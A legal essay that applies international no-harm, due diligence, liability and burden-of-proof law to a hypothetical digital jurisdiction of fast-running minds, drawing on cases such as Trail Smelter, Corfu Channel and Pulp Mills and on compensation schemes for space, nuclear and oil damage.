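The disagreement may matter less in practice than it appears to. Although the United States denies a general duty, it says that a state notified of harmful activity on its territory must take reasonable steps to address it. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, describe a patchwork of protective obligations and criticise the assumption that states either have agreed to one cyber rule or have no duty to behave diligently. The International Law Commission, which took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025, may clarify the law. Penelope Ridings, who leads the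 work, completed her first report in March 2026. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, called the subject one of the most complex in contemporary international law.

A duty that begins when a government learns of an attack may begin too late for fast minds. If officials took an hour to act on a warning, victims running a thousand times faster than humans would have to survive about 42 days of subjective time. Several governments that accept the duty, including Austria and Norway, say it does not require them to monitor all activity on their networks. *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026), by contrast, treats monitoring as part of the duty to prevent cyber harm. Constant monitoring would expose much private human communication, so a treaty might do better to let automatic systems on both sides block a connection as soon as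 they detect an attack.

#### Does lost data count as damage?

The Commission's articles apply only to harm from an activity's physical consequences. The Tallinn experts agreed that a cyber operation can cause transboundary harm without damaging objects or injuring people, according to Cyber Law Toolkit's *Transboundary harm*. The Netherlands also says the harm need not be physical. The Czech Republic gives the example of malware that impairs critical infrastructure, while Denmark excludes inconveniences and minor disruptions.

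A digital jurisdiction could also argue that deleting data is physical damage because it changes the electrical or magnetic state of a storage device. The change is tiny, but a small change in a human brain can kill. But every email also changes the state of a storage device, so a tribunal would have to look at what the change did to the digital mind. That would bring it close to the Tallinn experts' approach.

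### When the person harmed is software

The Commission defined harm as harm to "persons, property or the environment" and called the definition "self-explanatory". The definition is less clear when applied to digital minds, because a tribunal may assess the same loss very differently depending on whether it regards the mind as a person or as someone's property.

| Interference | Loss if the mind is property | Loss if the mind is a person |
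|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Missed work | Time, and contact with those still running |
| Slowing | Less work per hour | A life that falls behind everyone else's |
| Corruption | The cost of repair | Injury, or a changed personality |
| Deletion | The cost of restoring a backup | Recent memories, or life itself if there is no backup |
| Copying without consent | Lost licence fees | Control over who creates another version of oneself |

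If human courts refused to recognise digital persons, property law could protect software that someone owned but might leave free digital minds unprotected. A company could claim for the loss if a foreign attacker erased its software. But a digital jurisdiction would probably forbid anyone to own its inhabitants. If an attacker erased them and the hardware still worked, a human tribunal might find that the attack had harmed neither a person nor anyone's property. A treaty could avoid this by listing the five interferences as harms, without requiring the parties to agree on what a digital mind is.

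Copying is the hardest of the five to fit into the law. Bostrom and Shulman argue that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. The original may not know it has been copied, while the copy may wake up on a stranger's computer and be forced to work. The original could suffer too, since it and its related copies may earn their living from their shared skills and knowledge. Such knowledge might make up much of a digital state's wealth, and a single theft could destroy its value.

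The no-harm rule would cover this only in part. The articles apply only to harm that occurs outside the state of origin. If someone in human territory stole the copy and ran it there, its captivity would occur inside the state of origin, so the articles would not cover it. The digital jurisdiction might claim the copy as its citizen and demand its return, as governments can take up the cases of citizens whom another state has mistreated. The human government could reply that the copy had lived only in its territory. The digital jurisdiction's claim seems stronger, because otherwise kidnappers could change their victims' nationality by copying them, but it depends on human governments accepting that software can have a nationality.

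### Measuring a one-hour outage

Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to computing speed. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human would therefore experience a thousand hours, or about 42 days, in one hour. If the 10 gigawatts in the river example supported 10 million such minds, a one-hour blackout would prevent a total of about 1.1 million years of experience during that hour.

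Whether this loss is significant, meaning more than merely detectable, depends on how a tribunal measures it:

- By the clock, the jurisdiction has lost an hour, which might be no worse than an ordinary power cut.
- By subjective time, each inhabitant has lost 42 days. This would easily be significant.
- By experience, a perfectly paused mind has lost nothing. It has one thought before the outage and the next one after it.

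The last measure is too lenient. Someone anaesthetised by a stranger for six weeks would have a serious complaint, even if she felt nothing and woke up healthy. But the subjective measure can overstate the harm. She ages while she sleeps and so loses six weeks of a limited life, whereas a mind that does not age may lose none of its future and only have it delayed by an hour. Bostrom and Shulman compare survival as a brain emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma, which suggests that a pause need not be a kind of death.

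Who else was paused matters more, because a partial blackout could harm each victim more than a total one. If the whole jurisdiction stopped and restarted together, its inhabitants would be an hour behind the human world, but none would have fallen behind the others. If only half of them stopped, their friends and competitors in the other half would have lived through 42 days without them.

Slowing has a similar effect. If backup power kept everyone running at human speed for the hour, they would live through one hour instead of a thousand, and human affairs would seem to speed up a thousandfold. They might not have time to finish urgent work before the power failed completely.

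The most sensible test would combine the measures. A tribunal should treat an outage as significant if it destroys memories, leaves some minds far behind others, or interrupts work that safety or a livelihood depends on. It could use subjective time to judge how serious these effects were, without assuming that every paused hour was lost for ever. A brief, complete pause with perfect recovery would then usually count as an economic loss. The tribunal could use computer logs to establish who stopped and for how long, which would help meet the Commission's requirement that harm be measurable by objective standards.

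The market price of electricity would be a poor measure of the harm. At $150 a megawatt-hour, the missing electricity would have cost $1.5 million, so a tribunal that used this figure would value a year of experience at about $1.30.

### Refusing to sell chips

A human country could also weaken a digital society by refusing to supply it. The United States already restricts the use of advanced chips, including remote use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone exporting or transferring these chips needs a licence if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance,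 roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and linked data centers count together. Data centers already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The US Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

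If the United States applied such a rule to a digital jurisdiction, minds running on rented computers abroad might also get 90 days' notice. To minds running at a thousand times human speed, that would feel like almost 250 years. They could design a chip factory in that time, but building one would still take years of calendar time.

Refusing to sell chips is almost certainly not transboundary harm under present law, because nothing physical crosses the border and the loss results from a policy decision. The exclusion is sensible, because if every refusal to sell were a harm, any buyer could claim a right to its neighbour's goods. Holding back river water is different because the neighbouring state is already entitled to a share.

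The argument for an exception is strongest when the chips are replacements. Suppose a tenth of a jurisdiction's processors failed every year and nobody would sell it new ones. After five years it would have 59 percent of its original computing power. Its inhabitants could all survive by running at 59 percent of their former speed, but the losses would continue. A complete embargo could eventually threaten their survival, much as a food embargo threatens people who cannot grow their own. Even then, a rule against coercion or a treaty guaranteeing essential supplies would suit the problem better than a rule about pollution.

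Remote shutdown is different because a manufacturer in human territory would be interfering directly with chips already running in the digital jurisdiction. An accidental shutdown caused by a faulty update could fall under the no-harm rule, and a government that knowingly allowed a deliberate one could breach the *Corfu Channel* duty.

### The same standards for human governments

Human governments should expect digital ones to hold them to any standard they set. The Commission's balance of interests includes the standards an affected state applies at home, so a country that let its power stations heat a river to 30°C would struggle to hold a digital neighbour to a limit of 28°C.

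The same standard would sometimes require different conduct from different states, since the African Union and the Czech Republic both stress that what a state must do about cyber operations depends on its capacity. But human governments could not always use ignorance as an excuse. Norway considers a state more likely to be at fault if it misses malware that is publicly known and easy to detect.

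Human governments would also have to choose between a broad definition of harm, which would protect them more, and a narrow one, which would expose them to fewer claims. Under Costa Rica's view that non-physical harm counts, they could complain about disinformation from a digital jurisdiction, but they would also have to prevent malware from their territory that corrupted digital minds, even if it damaged no chips. Similarly, if humans argued that competition was a harm when it destroyed their livelihoods, digital minds could make the same argument about an embargo on the chips they needed to live.

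To be consistent, a digital society that counted a one-hour outage as 42 days would also have to count a day's warning as nearly three years, which would be ample time to save its inhabitants' memories and arrange backup power.

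## Paying for harm that care did not prevent

Suppose the digital jurisdiction in the river example designs its cooling system well and inspects it often, but a valve with a hidden flaw releases chemicals into the river. Fisheries across the border lose $5 million. The state of origin took proper care, so it has broken no rule, and under the duty of prevention alone the fisheries would bear the loss.

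They would be better off if the valve had failed because nobody inspected it. Under the law of state responsibility, a state that breaks an international obligation must make full reparation, which means wiping out the consequences of the breach as far as possible. Liability without fault is a duty to pay for harm even when nobody broke a rule or was careless. Many countries impose it in their own law, for example on companies that store explosives, but states have rarely accepted it towards each other.

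### Why states seldom pay without fault

Julio Barbosa, who took over the International Law Commission's work on cross-border harm in 1985, first proposed making the state of origin liable even when it was not at fault. According to Pemmaraju, critics objected that the activities causing the harm were lawful. By 1994 Barbosa had moved this no-fault liability to the operator, the company or agency that runs the activity, and left the state liable only for its own lack of care.

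The critics reasonably objected that a government that licensed a factory would in effect be insuring everyone abroad against it, while the factory's owners kept the profits. But if the state does not pay and the operator cannot, the victims get nothing. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noticed this gap in its 2011 opinion on seabed mining. It held that a state that sponsors a mining company owes nothing if it has taken all necessary and appropriate measures to make the company follow the rules, even if the company cannot pay for the damage it causes. The tribunal suggested a trust fund to cover the uncompensated damage.

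The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) recommend a similar solution for hazardous activities. Each state should ensure that foreign victims receive prompt and adequate compensation, normally from an operator that is liable without proof of fault. Industry or government funds should add money when the operator's resources run out. The principles are not binding, and the Commission did not try to establish which of them were already customary law. In 2004 a tribunal in a dispute between France and the Netherlands over salt in the Rhine held that the polluter-pays principle was not part of general international law either.

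The 2006 principles define the operator as whoever commands or controls the activity at the time of the incident, which can include a parent company or a state. This definition would suit a digital jurisdiction, because a court could hold the body that controlled the cooling system liable without deciding whether that body was a government. But like the 2001 articles, the principles cover only harm from physical consequences.

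### Four regimes that pay

Governments have accepted liability without fault for a few dangerous activities, and the European Union has added a regime for damage to nature:

| Regime | Who pays | Is proof of fault necessary? | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space objects that cause damage on the ground | The launching state | No | None |
| Nuclear plants under the Paris Convention | The operator, then public funds | No | At least €1.5 billion in three layers |
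| Oil tankers | The shipowner, then a fund that oil importers finance | No | Roughly $280 million, or $1 billion in countries that have joined a supplementary fund |
| EU Environmental Liability Directive | The operator | Not for listed activities | None in the directive |

#### Space objects

The Commission found that states had themselves accepted liability essentially only for activities in outer space. The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The state must pay for collisions in orbit only if it was at fault. Absolute liability was probably easier to accept in 1972 because governments carried out nearly all launches.

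A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. If digital minds launched their computers into orbit from a human spaceport, the country with the spaceport would therefore be liable for falling debris, even if no government recognised the digital jurisdiction.

The convention's best-known case began in January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some of them lethally. The Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) puts the cost of the search and clean-up at almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70. It left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway, according to *After the Fall*, an article in the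 McGill Law Journal. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, just under half the claim and about a fifth of the total cost, without expressly accepting legal liability.

Canada had an unusually strong case because the Soviet Union admitted the debris was its own. But a claims commission's award under the convention is binding only if both parties have agreed to be bound, so Canada had limited means of insisting on more. Canada also had to argue that radioactive debris on remote land was "damage to property", because the convention's definition of damage does not mention the environment.

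#### Nuclear plants

Nuclear law puts all the liability on the plant's operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, under a rule called channelling. Victims claim only against the operator, normally in the courts of the country where the accident happened. Tran traces the approach to the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private companies had been reluctant to build reactors because an accident could cost more than they or their insurers could pay. The Act required operators to buy private insurance of $50 million to $65 million and added a federal guarantee above that.

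Under the Paris Convention, as Tran describes it, nuclear operators must have at least €700 million of cover, the country with the plant adds at least €500 million, and the member states together add at least €300 million. Claims for property damage generally expire after ten years, but updated rules allow thirty for injury because cancers can take decades to appear. During the drafting, Germany and Austria objected that channelling liability to the operator would protect careless suppliers. It does, but without it, victims would have to work out which contractor was to blame and might never be paid.

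These rules do not help victims in cases the conventions don't cover. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 spread radioactive fallout across much of Europe, yet no government brought a claim against the Soviet Union, which had joined neither of the two main nuclear liability conventions. Governments with their own reactors may also have been wary of setting a precedent. The accident led to two new conventions, on early warning and emergency assistance, but neither set up a compensation scheme for victims.

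#### Oil tankers and lost income

At a conference in 1969, governments disagreed about whether the owner of a tanker or the owner of its cargo should pay for spills. They chose the shipowner, but companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea also pay into an international fund. The fund pays when the damage exceeds the limit on the shipowner's liability.

The oil regime is more generous than most about purely economic loss, meaning lost income without injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. A fisher who cannot fish in polluted water can recover even if the boat is clean, and so can a hotel beside a polluted beach. The fund generally rejects claims from businesses affected less directly, such as a laundry that washes the hotel's sheets. The Northport traders in the Trail Smelter case would probably fail under this regime too.

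The regime provides less compensation for harm to nature itself, covering only lost profits and reasonable measures to restore the environment. In 1980, the fund resolved not to pay sums calculated from theoretical models. National courts have also struggled with such claims. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off France in 1978, an American court refused to award damages for the marine life that the oil had killed, because nobody had owned it.

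The EU directive does roughly the reverse. Public authorities can make an operator repair damage to protected species, water or land, and environmental groups can ask them to act. But the directive gives private victims no right to compensation for injuries, damaged property or lost income, so the fisheries in the river example would have to sue under national law. Member states may excuse a blameless operator from the cost of harm that its permit expressly allowed. If the digital jurisdiction's permit had set too high a temperature limit, taxpayers might have to pay to restore the river.

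### The price of a damaged wetland

A fund that pays for damage to nature has to value that damage, although most of nature has no market price. The leading example of such a valuation is the International Court of Justice's 2018 award to Costa Rica, its first for environmental damage and only its third award of compensation of any kind. Nicaragua had sent troops into Costa Rican territory and dug channels through a protected wetland. The award was based on state responsibility because Nicaragua had breached international law, but a no-fault fund could value damage in the same way.

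Nicaragua had cleared 6.19 hectares and felled nearly 300 trees. Costa Rica claimed about $2.8 million for the loss of timber, carbon storage, wildlife habitat and other benefits over 50 years, taking many of its values from studies of other ecosystems in countries such as Mexico and Thailand. Nicaragua proposed $309 per hectare per year, the rate Costa Rica pays landowners to protect habitat, and calculated that it owed at most $34,987.

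The International Court of Justice rejected both methods. It thought a single 50-year recovery period could not be right, since different parts of an ecosystem recover at different speeds. It also held that payments to landowners compensate them for what they give up and do not necessarily reflect what a wetland is worth. The Court instead valued the damaged ecosystem as a whole. It started from a second Nicaraguan estimate of $84,296, found that this undervalued the lost habitat, carbon storage and raw materials, and awarded $120,000 without showing how it calculated the increase.

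The Court also awarded $2,708 for restoration, $236,032 for expenses and $20,150 in interest. Most of the expenses were for a dyke Costa Rica built to keep the river out of one of the channels. The Court refused compensation for the ordinary salaries of Costa Rican officials. Canada had similarly left such costs out of its claim for Cosmos 954. The total award was $378,891, less than 6 percent of the $6.7 million Costa Rica had claimed.

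The environmental award comes to about $19,400 a hectare. At that rate, a digital jurisdiction that ruined 1,000 hectares of riverside wetland would owe $19.4 million, about what it would spend on electricity in 13 hours at $150 a megawatt-hour. The Court was valuing damage to a wetland that was already growing back, so permanent damage should cost more. Even so, an award this size would do little to deter a rich polluter.

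### Could AI have such a scheme?

In January 2026, Tran compared several of these schemes as possible models for cross-border harm from AI. Tran adopts a classification of risks by complexity and by how long the response takes. A nuclear accident is comparatively simple, but its effects last for decades. A financial crash is complex and requires a response within days, while environmental decline is both complex and slow. Tran argues that AI could cause harm of every kind, so no single scheme would be enough.

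Tran's best example of fast compensation without fault comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. International programmes paid people injured by vaccines, including in countries with weak courts, without making them prove that a manufacturer was careless. Tran's financial example, the International Monetary Fund, is less useful because, although it can respond quickly to a crisis, it mainly lends to governments and does not compensate victims.

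Tran doubts that governments will agree on anything similar for AI. Vaccines protect the public, whereas AI companies work mainly for profit, so under a publicly funded scheme taxpayers might cover the losses while shareholders keep the gains. High insurance requirements could exclude poor countries. Channelling is also harder, because a small company may build a product on a model that another company trained abroad. Above all, the United States and China are competing in AI and have little reason to trust each other's reports of accidents. The paper therefore does not propose a specific institution.

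The worry about channelling is less serious for the river example, where one operator controls the cooling system. But political rivalry could be just as damaging as Tran fears, because if one river basin charged for the risk, digital minds could run their computers in another that did not. A scheme for the river would probably have to begin as a condition of the permit or the founding treaty, while the digital side still needed human consent.

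### A scheme for the river

The operator of the computers would be liable without fault for physical harm across the border. If the digital government ran the computers itself, it would be the operator and would have to waive immunity from these claims. Money would come from three layers:

| Layer | Source | Amount per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Insurance, or a deposit in human territory | First $500 million |
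| Fund | A levy on computing power | Next $1 billion |
| Reserve | Loans from the governments on both sides | Next $5 billion |

Electricity use is a better basis for the levy than the number of calculations, because the heat in the river depends on it and a meter can record it. A levy of $1 a megawatt-hour on 10 gigawatts would raise about $88 million a year and add less than 1 percent to a power price of $150 a megawatt-hour. Filling the fund would take more than eleven years, so the founders would need to lend it $1 billion at the start. Human data centers on the same river should pay at the same rate, because the Commission's principles oppose discrimination by nationality and an equal levy would be easier to defend to the digital side.

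Making the reserve a loan addresses Tran's worry about taxpayers. If a disaster used up all $5 billion, raising the levy to $10 a megawatt-hour would repay it in about six years, not counting interest. The digital government should also pledge assets outside its own territory, because a disaster that shut down its computers would also stop the levy.

The $6.5 billion cap would apply only to liability without fault. The reason for a cap is that insurers will not sell unlimited cover, and unlimited liability is worth little against an operator with no assets. But a state of origin that had neglected its duty of prevention would owe full reparation, and an operator that had acted recklessly would lose the cap, as a shipowner does under the oil rules.

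#### Slow heat damage

Suppose the jurisdiction lawfully releases 1.3 gigawatts of heat into the river, warming it by 0.3°C at normal flow. Over ten years, climate change warms the river by another 0.4°C, and the fishery's annual catch falls by $3 million. No accident has happened, and the Commission notes that claims for gradual damage are uncommon because the cause is hard to prove.

The fund could easily afford to pay. If it divided the loss in proportion to each source's warming, it would owe about $1.3 million a year, or 1.5 percent of its income from the levy. The division is crude, since the fish might have survived either amount of warming alone. Fishers would need longer to file claims than the ten years that nuclear law allows for property damage.

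A simpler method would be to pay the downstream region a fixed sum for each tenth of a degree that the jurisdiction adds at the border. The Trail Smelter tribunal objected that fixed payments would burden the smelter, but that objection is weaker here because the levy has already raised the money. Some people would receive too much and others too little, but the payments would arrive every year without a lawsuit.

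#### Sudden catastrophe

Suppose a chemical store collapses into the dry-season river. Five million people lose their drinking water and farmers lose a harvest. If the damage comes to $4 billion, the operator pays $500 million, the fund $1 billion and the reserve $2.5 billion. The scheme works well in this case because everyone can see the cause and the money is already available.

If the damage were $10 billion, the scheme would cover 65 percent. It should pay for deaths and injuries in full before dividing the rest, because an injured person is usually less able to absorb a loss than a company. The uncovered $3.5 billion would fall on the victims or their government unless somebody had been at fault. A higher cap would reduce that risk but require a larger levy or larger loans.

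### Buying the right to harm

If payment is the only rule, a jurisdiction that earns trillions of dollars could treat these payments as a small fee for ruining a river. Damages under international law are not meant to punish, and the award to Costa Rica shows that a court may put a low value on nature. A flat levy has another weakness, which is that it charges careful operators the same rate as careless ones.

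It would help somewhat if insurers charged careless operators more and the levy rose after each accident. In a 1987 case about a gas leak, India's Supreme Court went further and held that a larger and more prosperous company should pay more for the same kind of harm. Such a rule would deter rich operators better, but it would give their victims more than they had lost. The extra money could go to the fund instead.

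A price may still fail to deter a polluter that is rich enough, so the scheme needs limits that nobody can pay to exceed. According to the Commission's commentary, the operator's liability does not absolve the state of its duty to prevent harm, which supports such limits. If the river at the border reached 28°C, for example, the operator would have to stop releasing heat into it, however much money the fund held. An automatic cut in computing power would be a better sanction than a fine because it would affect a rich jurisdiction at least as much as a poor one.

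Some payments for harm are acceptable. If a fishery willingly sold its business to the digital jurisdiction, its owners would have no complaint about the warmer water. But the river also matters to other people, and their government could refuse payment on their behalf, much as Georgia could insist on clean air in its 1907 case against the Tennessee smelters.

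## Who must prove harm, and how surely

A downstream fishery that claims from a no-fault fund does not have to prove that anyone was careless. It must still show that its fish died and that warm water from the digital jurisdiction killed them. A government that wants to stop the discharge before any fish die has a harder task, because it must prove harm that has not happened yet.

### Burden, standard and disclosure

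The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence leaves a fact unsettled. The standard of proof is how sure the tribunal must be before it treats the fact as established. A party with a duty to produce evidence must hand over what it has, whichever side that helps, but this duty does not by itself determine who loses.

Suppose the fishery bears the burden of proof, and the evidence suggests a 60 percent chance that warm water killed the fish and a 40 percent chance that disease did. The fishery wins if it only has to show that its account is more likely than not. It loses if it must provide "clear and convincing evidence", which courts do not define as a percentage but lawyers often put at around 75 percent. The cooling system's temperature logs might raise or lower the 60 percent figure, so a duty to produce them could matter more than the choice of standard.

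International courts start from the rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, so the affected state usually has to prove everything. The Trail Smelter tribunal required "reasonable proof" of an injury, its cause and the resulting damage, according to the United Nations text. Gathering that proof can be expensive. The United States asked for $38,658 for its investigations between July 1936 and September 1940, more than the $34,807 it claimed for fume damage in the three years from October 1937, but it recovered neither sum.

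### From New York Bay to the Columbia River

The standard in the tribunal's famous rule came from a dispute about sewage. New Jersey planned a sewer to carry waste from Paterson, Newark and nearby towns and discharge about 120 million gallons a day into Upper New York Bay. New York sued in 1908, before the sewer existed, so the case depended on predictions. The experts agreed that dissolved oxygen was the best measure of pollution, but their estimates of how much the water needed to stay free of bad smells ranged from 25 to 50 percent of saturation.

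In the U.S. Supreme Court case *New York v. New Jersey* (1921), Justice John Clarke wrote that New York's burden of proof was "much greater than that imposed upon a complainant in an ordinary suit". The Court would control one state's conduct at another's request only if clear and convincing evidence showed that the threatened harm was serious.

New York's own behaviour weakened its evidence. New York City and its surroundings were putting about 900 million gallons of untreated sewage into the harbour every day, and the city's latest plans were for treatment similar to New Jersey's but less thorough. The area's population had also grown by more than 100,000 a year since 1906. Clarke reasoned that if New York's experts were right about the effects of sewage, the harbour should have been indisputably foul by 1919, yet the experts were still disputing its condition.

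New Jersey's sewerage commissioners had also promised, in a 1910 agreement with the federal government, that the sewage would leave no visible particles, smells or grease in the bay and would not use up enough oxygen to interfere with major fish life. Federal officials could inspect the works and stop the discharge if the commissioners broke the agreement. New York objected that nobody would be able to tell this sewage from everyone else's. The Court thought inspectors probably could, by testing it before it entered the bay. It dismissed the suit but left New York free to sue again if the sewer did harm once it was running, and suggested that the states would do better to study the problem together.

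The Trail Smelter tribunal quoted the U.S. Supreme Court's passage on proof and said that it applied equally to the tribunal's own "extraordinary power" under the convention. The Court was explaining when it would order a state to change its conduct. The tribunal stretched that standard by making it part of a general rule on what a state may do, so a reader could easily take it as a condition for compensation as well.

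There is less reason for such a high standard when only money is at stake. A claimant can return a mistaken payment, but a city cannot recover the months it spent without a sewer. The tribunal itself accepted approximate sums once the United States had proved damage. A later tribunal could sensibly require clear and convincing evidence before stopping a digital jurisdiction's computers, and apply the ordinary standard to a claim for compensation for dead fish.

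### When the other side holds the evidence

A neighbour can measure the river at the border but cannot see inside the cooling system. The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in the *Corfu Channel* case, which arose after mines damaged two British warships in October 1946. Britain first suggested that Albania had laid the mines, then focused on a claim that Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's help. A witness, Lieutenant-Commander Kovacic, said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav vessels. The court found his testimony insufficient because such a serious charge required more certainty (International Court of Justice, 1949).

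Britain's remaining argument was that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The Court held that a state's control over its territory does not shift the burden of proof. But this control often prevents the victim from getting direct evidence, so the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield. Albania had been watching the channel closely enough to fire at passing ships. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. The Court's experts tested at the site what lookouts could see at night. Albania had also protested when Britain swept the mines, but had not complained about whoever laid them or opened an inquiry.

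The judgment let a victim rely more on inference, but the inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". Suppose the river at the border warmed by three degrees one night. The downstream country could rely on gauges above and below the digital city, satellite images and records of electricity imports. If this evidence allowed only one explanation, a tribunal could accept it without seeing the cooling system's logs. The Court also said that a state may have to explain what happened on its territory, and cannot avoid this by replying that it does not know.

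Argentina sued Uruguay over pulp mills on Uruguay's side of the river that forms their border. It argued that the precautionary approach in the two countries' 1975 treaty either required Uruguay to prove that the mills were safe or divided the burden of proof equally. The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). It held that precaution might help to interpret the treaty but did not bring about "a reversal of the burden of proof". Argentina received no compensation for the alleged pollution.

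Two other parts of the ruling would help a downstream country. The International Court of Justice expected the respondent to cooperate by providing any evidence it held that could help settle the case. It also held both sides to the rule that a party must prove its own assertions. If a digital jurisdiction claimed that a drought, rather than its cooling system, had killed the fish, it would have to produce evidence of the drought's effects.

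Both countries had invoked the precautionary principle, but the Court declined to discuss it. In *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, the judge regretted that the Court had missed "a unique occasion" to do so.

### Acting before the science is settled

Under the precautionary principle, as worded in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This wording does not mention the burden of proof. Some lawyers interpret the principle more broadly, and Ambrus (2012), in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof*, notes that one interpretation would shift the burden in decisions between states.

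The best-known judicial argument for such a shift came from a case about French nuclear tests in the Pacific. In 1974 the International Court of Justice closed New Zealand's case against the tests because France had promised to stop testing in the atmosphere, but New Zealand could return if the basis of that judgment changed. New Zealand returned in 1995, when France announced a new series of underground tests. The court dismissed the request by 12 votes to 3 because the earlier judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests, so the majority did not need to decide who must prove that a test is safe.

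Judge Christopher Weeramantry did address the question in his dissent from the International Court of Justice (1995) order. He pointed out that France had all the direct information. New Zealand had to rely largely on three limited scientific visits to Mururoa atoll, and France had allowed none to Fangataufa, where the larger explosions took place. One visiting team, led by Jacques Cousteau, had concluded that radioactive material could leak within 100 to 300 years, much sooner than earlier estimates. France accused New Zealand of imagining "disasters of Hollywoodian proportions" and insisted that the tests were safe.

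Weeramantry thought international law already supported requiring a party whose actions threaten harm to prove that the harm would not happen. But he left the burden on New Zealand and asked only whether it had made a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to call for an answer. In the river example, this more modest approach has the advantage that the downstream country would have to produce more than a fear before the digital jurisdiction had to open its records.

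Two later disputes reached the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which hears cases under the main treaty on the oceans. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites both in discussing what precaution requires. In the Southern Bluefin Tuna cases of 1999, Australia and New Zealand wanted to stop Japan's experimental fishing for a badly depleted species. Scientists disagreed about whether the extra catch would do lasting damage. The tribunal called for "prudence and caution" and told all three countries to keep to their last agreed catch limits while the dispute continued. A later panel found that it had no jurisdiction and lifted the order.

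In the MOX Plant case of 2001, Ireland tried to stop Britain from opening a factory by the Irish Sea that would make nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium. The tribunal let the plant open, but held that prudence and caution required the two governments to exchange information about its risks and devise ways to deal with them. It had limited fishing in the tuna case without settling the science, but here it required only cooperation. Neither order made a country prove that its activity was safe.

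### The case for making the digital side prove safety

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden want to apply precaution to AI. They argue that international law already obliges governments to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction, because the danger is grave and uncertain and waiting for proof could be fatal. They base this duty partly on the right to life. They would also shift the burden to AI developers, who would have to understand a system's potential harms before putting it on the market.

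Some treaties provide precedents for such a shift. If Britain and France wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea, a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic required them to report studies showing that the dumping would not endanger people or marine life. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that a general reversal of the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support.

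The argument is about developers, but three of its reasons could apply to a digital jurisdiction. Such a jurisdiction holds the relevant data and controls the activity, and some of the harm it might do would be irreversible. Each reason is sound up to a point.

The digital side would indeed have the data. A population that can simulate its own cooling system would know far more about it than human inspectors could learn from a border gauge. But this is a more direct argument for a duty to disclose evidence than for a duty to prove safety, which can never be proved with certainty. Even if a computer verifies that the control software never opens a valve too far, the valve itself may have a hidden flaw. A human government that wanted to stop the project could keep asking for another study. A rule that required proof of safety would have to name a measurable result, such as a maximum river temperature,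 and a level of confidence.

Control over a hazard is a good reason to make someone pay for precautions. But if it also reversed the burden of proof, digital governments could easily use that rule against humans, who control power stations, chip factories and computer networks that could harm digital minds. A digital government could demand proof that no human laboratory would ever release malware capable of corrupting its people. It might also need only an afternoon for a safety study that would take human engineers two years, so the rule could delay human projects much longer than digital ones even if it applied equally to both sides.

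Irreversible harm is the best of the three reasons, because compensation cannot bring back an extinct species. But preventing an activity can also do permanent harm. If a digital jurisdiction were developing a medicine, people might die while it waited for permission to switch on its computers. Stopping an activity can also be worse than never starting it. Sulyok gives the example of cooling the Earth with reflective particles, which might have to continue for centuries because stopping would cause a sudden jump in temperature. Similarly, if some digital minds could not survive a pause, an order to shut down their computers would kill them. It therefore makes sense to require more proof of safety before the computers are built than after digital minds are running on them.

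Critics of AI regulation make a broader version of the argument about delay. Druzin and colleagues report that the law professor John McGinnis considers AI's benefits certain and the danger of extinction speculative, and would postpone regulation until governments know more. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised the precautionary principle as paralysing, because acting and failing to act both carry risks. But he accepts a version of it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and thinks a large safety margin makes sense in those cases.

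### What each kind of mistake costs

The disagreement is partly about which mistake is worse. Let p be the probability that an activity would cause serious harm. Let C be the cost of wrongly restricting a harmless activity, and H the cost of wrongly allowing a harmful one. Restricting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because it is a mistake only if the activity is harmless. Allowing has an expected cost of p × H. Restricting is therefore better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

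p > C / (C + H)

If wrongly allowing the activity would be nine times as bad as wrongly restricting it, the threshold for restricting it is a 10 percent probability of harm. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. A tribunal that requires 75 percent is in effect treating a wrongful restriction as three times as bad as a wrongful permission.

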